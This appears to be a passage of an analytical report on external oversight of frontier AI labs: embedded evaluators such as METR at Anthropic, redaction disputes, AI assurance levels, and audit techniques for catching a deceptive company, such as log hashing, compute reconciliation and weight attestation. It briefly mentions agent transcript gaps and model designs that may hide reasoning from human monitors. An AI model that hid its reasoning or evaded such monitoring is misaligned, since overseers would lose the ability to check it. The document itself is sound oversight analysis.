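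Anthropic and OpenAI had separately promised embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic announced the first in September, choosing Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) acknowledged that no standards yet existed for what such evaluators should see or how they should report. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) pointed out that Anthropic will pay the firm that evaluates it, though Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better.

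METR followed in October. Six of its staff now have Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same access as the company's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic says it cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may criticise these publicly without revealing the redacted material. Newer evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the biological and chemical weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, needs permission to publish.

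The table covers arrangements whose terms are public.

| Arrangement | Who chooses and pays the overseer | What it may inspect | Surprise visits | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The EU, with public money | Documents and models, including source code | Not mentioned in the rules on models | Decisions, minus trade secrets |
| California and New York laws | The state | Mainly reports that developers write | No routine visits | Redacted safety plans and general summaries |
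| White House accord | Not specified; probably each company | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic chooses; METR relies mostly on donations | Most internal systems | Unnecessary, because its staff work there | METR's findings, with redactions |
| Faculty at Anthropic | Anthropic chooses and pays | Not settled when announced | Not settled when announced | Reports that Anthropic may first have to approve |

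Anthropic compared METR's role with that of the inspectors whom regulators place permanently in large banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The comparison is too generous, because a bank cannot choose or dismiss its inspectors, whereas METR is there at Anthropic's invitation. Under the criteria in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), an evaluator should not hold shares in the company or depend on it financially, but METR still depends on Anthropic for access.

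### What METR could publish

Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators published. Anthropic says this does not describe all its discussions. OpenAI says it redacts confidential information but does not seek approval over whole reports.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), its first major publication under close access, examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The evaluators could share their highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. For this assessment, it had the right to remove anything that was not already public, while in October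 it had described only narrow categories of redaction. The two sets of terms may come from different agreements.

METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. That is much better than an ordinary report that doesn't disclose what it leaves out, and it resembles what KPMG did when it listed the records Wirecard had not supplied. But METR also said that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently, and outsiders cannot check METR's reading.

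The investigation at OpenAI shows that outside evaluators can be influenced even without threats. METR and Redwood first planned to spend two days at the company, but stayed for six days over three visits. They noticed gaps in the transcripts of the agents' activity and received a more complete set only on the last visit. They stand by their report and praised the access they eventually got, but they also said that worry about deterring developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents had influenced their drafting and redactions.

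More than 200 researchers have signed a public letter from evaluators asking for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. These are reasonable minimum terms, but companies can decline them until a law requires them.

### Auditing a company that may be lying

Most of these reviews assume that the company is basically honest. In 2025, for example, METR reviewed an Anthropic risk report using METR's earlier tests and three kinds of confidential evidence from Anthropic: existing internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. This process lets an honest company correct an auditor's misunderstandings, but a dishonest one can brief its staff before the interviews and choose which documents to supply.

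*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, to show how much an audit relies on what the company itself claims.

| Level | What it means | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The best of current practice, with heavy reliance on what the company provides | Recommended as a baseline for all advanced AI |
| AAL-2 | More confidential access, less reliance on the company's statements, and a wider look at the organisation | Recommended soon for the leading developers |
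| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions still, across systems and decision-making | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

An auditor who suspects deception first has to know what a complete set of evidence looks like. METR and Redwood spotted missing transcripts, but they might not have noticed a better-hidden omission. A developer could make later deletions detectable by sending an outside body a hash, or fingerprint, of its logs every hour. The hash would not reveal events that the system never recorded. To test for those, the auditor could have an authorised employee make a harmless but forbidden request, then check whether the log recorded it and whether anyone responded.

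Auditors can also check how much computing power a developer uses. Suppose a cloud provider's bills show that a developer used 100 million chip-hours in a quarter, but the developer's list of training runs, experiments and customer services accounts for only 93 million. The other seven million may have gone to failed jobs and idle machines, or to a model that the company did not mention. The auditor can ask for an explanation and test it against the provider's records. A developer that owns its data centres is harder to check, and the auditor might have to compare its figures with electricity use.

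The auditor also has to check that the model it tests is the one the company runs. A company could submit a cautious version for tests and run a different one for customers or its own researchers. The auditor could use attestation to compare the hash of the weights a server is running with the hash of the model it tested. It would have to choose the servers itself, without notice, because otherwise the company could load the tested model on just the few servers to be inspected.

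Auditors can still learn things from staff that they cannot learn from machines. METR has proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff. Brundage and colleagues would combine these with access to training processes, computing records and internal decisions. The auditor should pick some interviewees at random, because if it speaks only to volunteers, managers may guess who complained.

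These checks would make a large deception difficult because many records and employees' accounts would have to match. A small one is harder to find. If a chief executive asks two engineers in person to copy some weights onto a machine outside the monitored system, there may be no record to compare. "Ruling out" significant deception therefore seems an ambitious promise even for AAL-4, which requires technology that does not yet exist, according to the paper that defines it.

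They want auditors to disclose financial ties and observe a waiting period before moving between auditing and industry jobs. Standard contracts would make it harder for companies to shop for a friendly auditor. They also propose an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the body that supervises the accounting firms of American listed companies. EY's failure to ask Wirecard's bank for confirmation is a good reason to supervise auditors. Several of them work at METR and other groups that evaluate AI, so they may benefit from demand for audits, but the proposals would constrain those groups too.

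### Regulators, auditors, whistleblowers and journalists

Each kind of overseer has a different weakness, as the earlier cases show.

| Overseer | What it can see | What it can compel | What it can disclose | How others can coerce, capture or silence it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Whatever the law lets it demand | Documents, answers and sometimes changes, backed by fines | Decisions, usually without trade secrets | Political pressure, national pride, the hope of an industry job, secrecy laws |
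| Auditor | Whatever the contract allows | Nothing, but it can refuse to approve or resign | An opinion, often after redactions | The client can end its fees or access, choose a friendlier rival or stage the evidence |
| Whistleblower | What she sees at work, including things nobody wrote down | Nothing | Reports to officials with some protection; more to the press at her own risk | Dismissal, lawsuits, threats to her family or the loss of a work visa |
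| Journalist | What sources and public records provide | Nothing | Almost anything the paper can defend in court | Lawsuits, criminal complaints, frightened sources and owners with other interests |

Journalists can usually publish the most, but they have the least access to what happens inside a company. Embedded evaluators see much more but may have to remove much of it before publishing. Whistleblowers can help other overseers by telling a regulator which document to demand or a reporter which customer to call, so a company that frightens its staff weakens those overseers too.

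These overseers can also fail for the same reason. If a regulator, an auditor and a newspaper all rely on the same anonymous employee, they have only one piece of evidence between them. At OpenAI, the emails, the outside researchers' findings and the agents' transcripts came from different people and records, so together they are stronger evidence than several articles quoting the same dissatisfied group.

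### Does oversight create more insiders?

An evaluator with access to a laboratory is another person whom a foreign intelligence service can recruit or threaten. Attackers have already targeted the evaluator METR. In its August 2026 security update, METR (2026) reported that thieves stole a key to its paid AI services in March and ran up a large bill. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an entry point that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it considered both incidents near-misses and then spent more on security.

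An evaluator working inside several companies would be a particularly good target for recruitment, because they could reveal secrets from all of them. According to The Indian Express, the companies have discussed barring evaluators from working inside two laboratories at once, and also having employees observe them. Barring simultaneous work is sensible, though it would require many more qualified evaluators. Having employees observe evaluators would make it hard for anyone to tell an evaluator about a manager's misconduct.

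Much of the risk from evaluators depends on whether they can act as well as read. Six people reading documents and logs on company laptops add little to the risk already posed by a workforce of thousands, provided they cannot copy weights or change the logs. An outside approver who can authorise a weight export is closer to a key holder, and needs similar vetting and protection. The same person should not do both jobs, because she would be auditing her own approvals.

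### Secrets that matter to safety

Companies have good reason to fear leaks. Ding took designs for Google's data centres to start a competitor, and an evaluator could do the same. But the most valuable commercial secrets may also matter most for safety. Before their dismissal, the OpenAI researchers warned about new designs that might make models more capable while hiding more of their reasoning. Anthropic excludes model architecture from METR's access because of the high risk of leaks, so METR cannot look up whether the company is moving towards such a design. It can test how well humans can monitor the model only after Anthropic has built it.

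Brundage and colleagues suggest letting a few members of an audit team read the most sensitive material on site under strict confidentiality. The public would get a redacted report, while the board and sometimes regulators would get the full one. This is a good compromise if the board will act on bad news. A third party should settle disagreements between the company and the auditor over redactions, because otherwise the company would decide for itself whether an embarrassing fact is a trade secret.

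AI companies have a stronger case for keeping the details of their defences secret than for hiding how well those defences work. An auditor can report that an intruder got past the cameras, or that nobody responded to the alarm for six hours, without publishing where the cameras are.

### A government on both sides

Anthropic signed the White House accord days after a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk. The president wants evaluators to check the company, but he had also ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. A regulator in a dispute with a company could use an inspection to punish a critic or to find out which employees oppose a government contract.

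That is a strong argument against giving the executive branch sole control of AI oversight, but a weaker one against oversight in general. Anthropic's case in California went as well as it did partly because officials had to defend their claims before a judge. State regulators and foreign governments answer to different voters, and Congress can call witnesses the president would rather not hear. But another court accepted much of the Pentagon's argument, and state officials cannot examine classified uses of a model.

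Auditors offer even less protection against a secret order. METR is an American organisation, so a gag order could bind its staff as well as Anthropic's. A foreign auditor would be harder to silence, but the Pentagon would not let it observe military use of Claude, and the auditor's own government might make demands of it. Outside oversight works better when a company is hiding something from the government than when the two are hiding it together.

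Companies and evaluators can still agree in advance on what they will report. For example, METR could publish each quarter whether Anthropic had denied it access to any system it was normally allowed to see. If a secret order closed off part of the company, METR might have to omit that statement, and readers could reasonably ask why. A government could try to ban the omission too, or order METR to repeat the old statement. In the United States, forcing someone to publish a falsehood would be legally harder than forcing them to keep quiet, though courts have not settled how far the protection against compelled speech extends when national security is involved.
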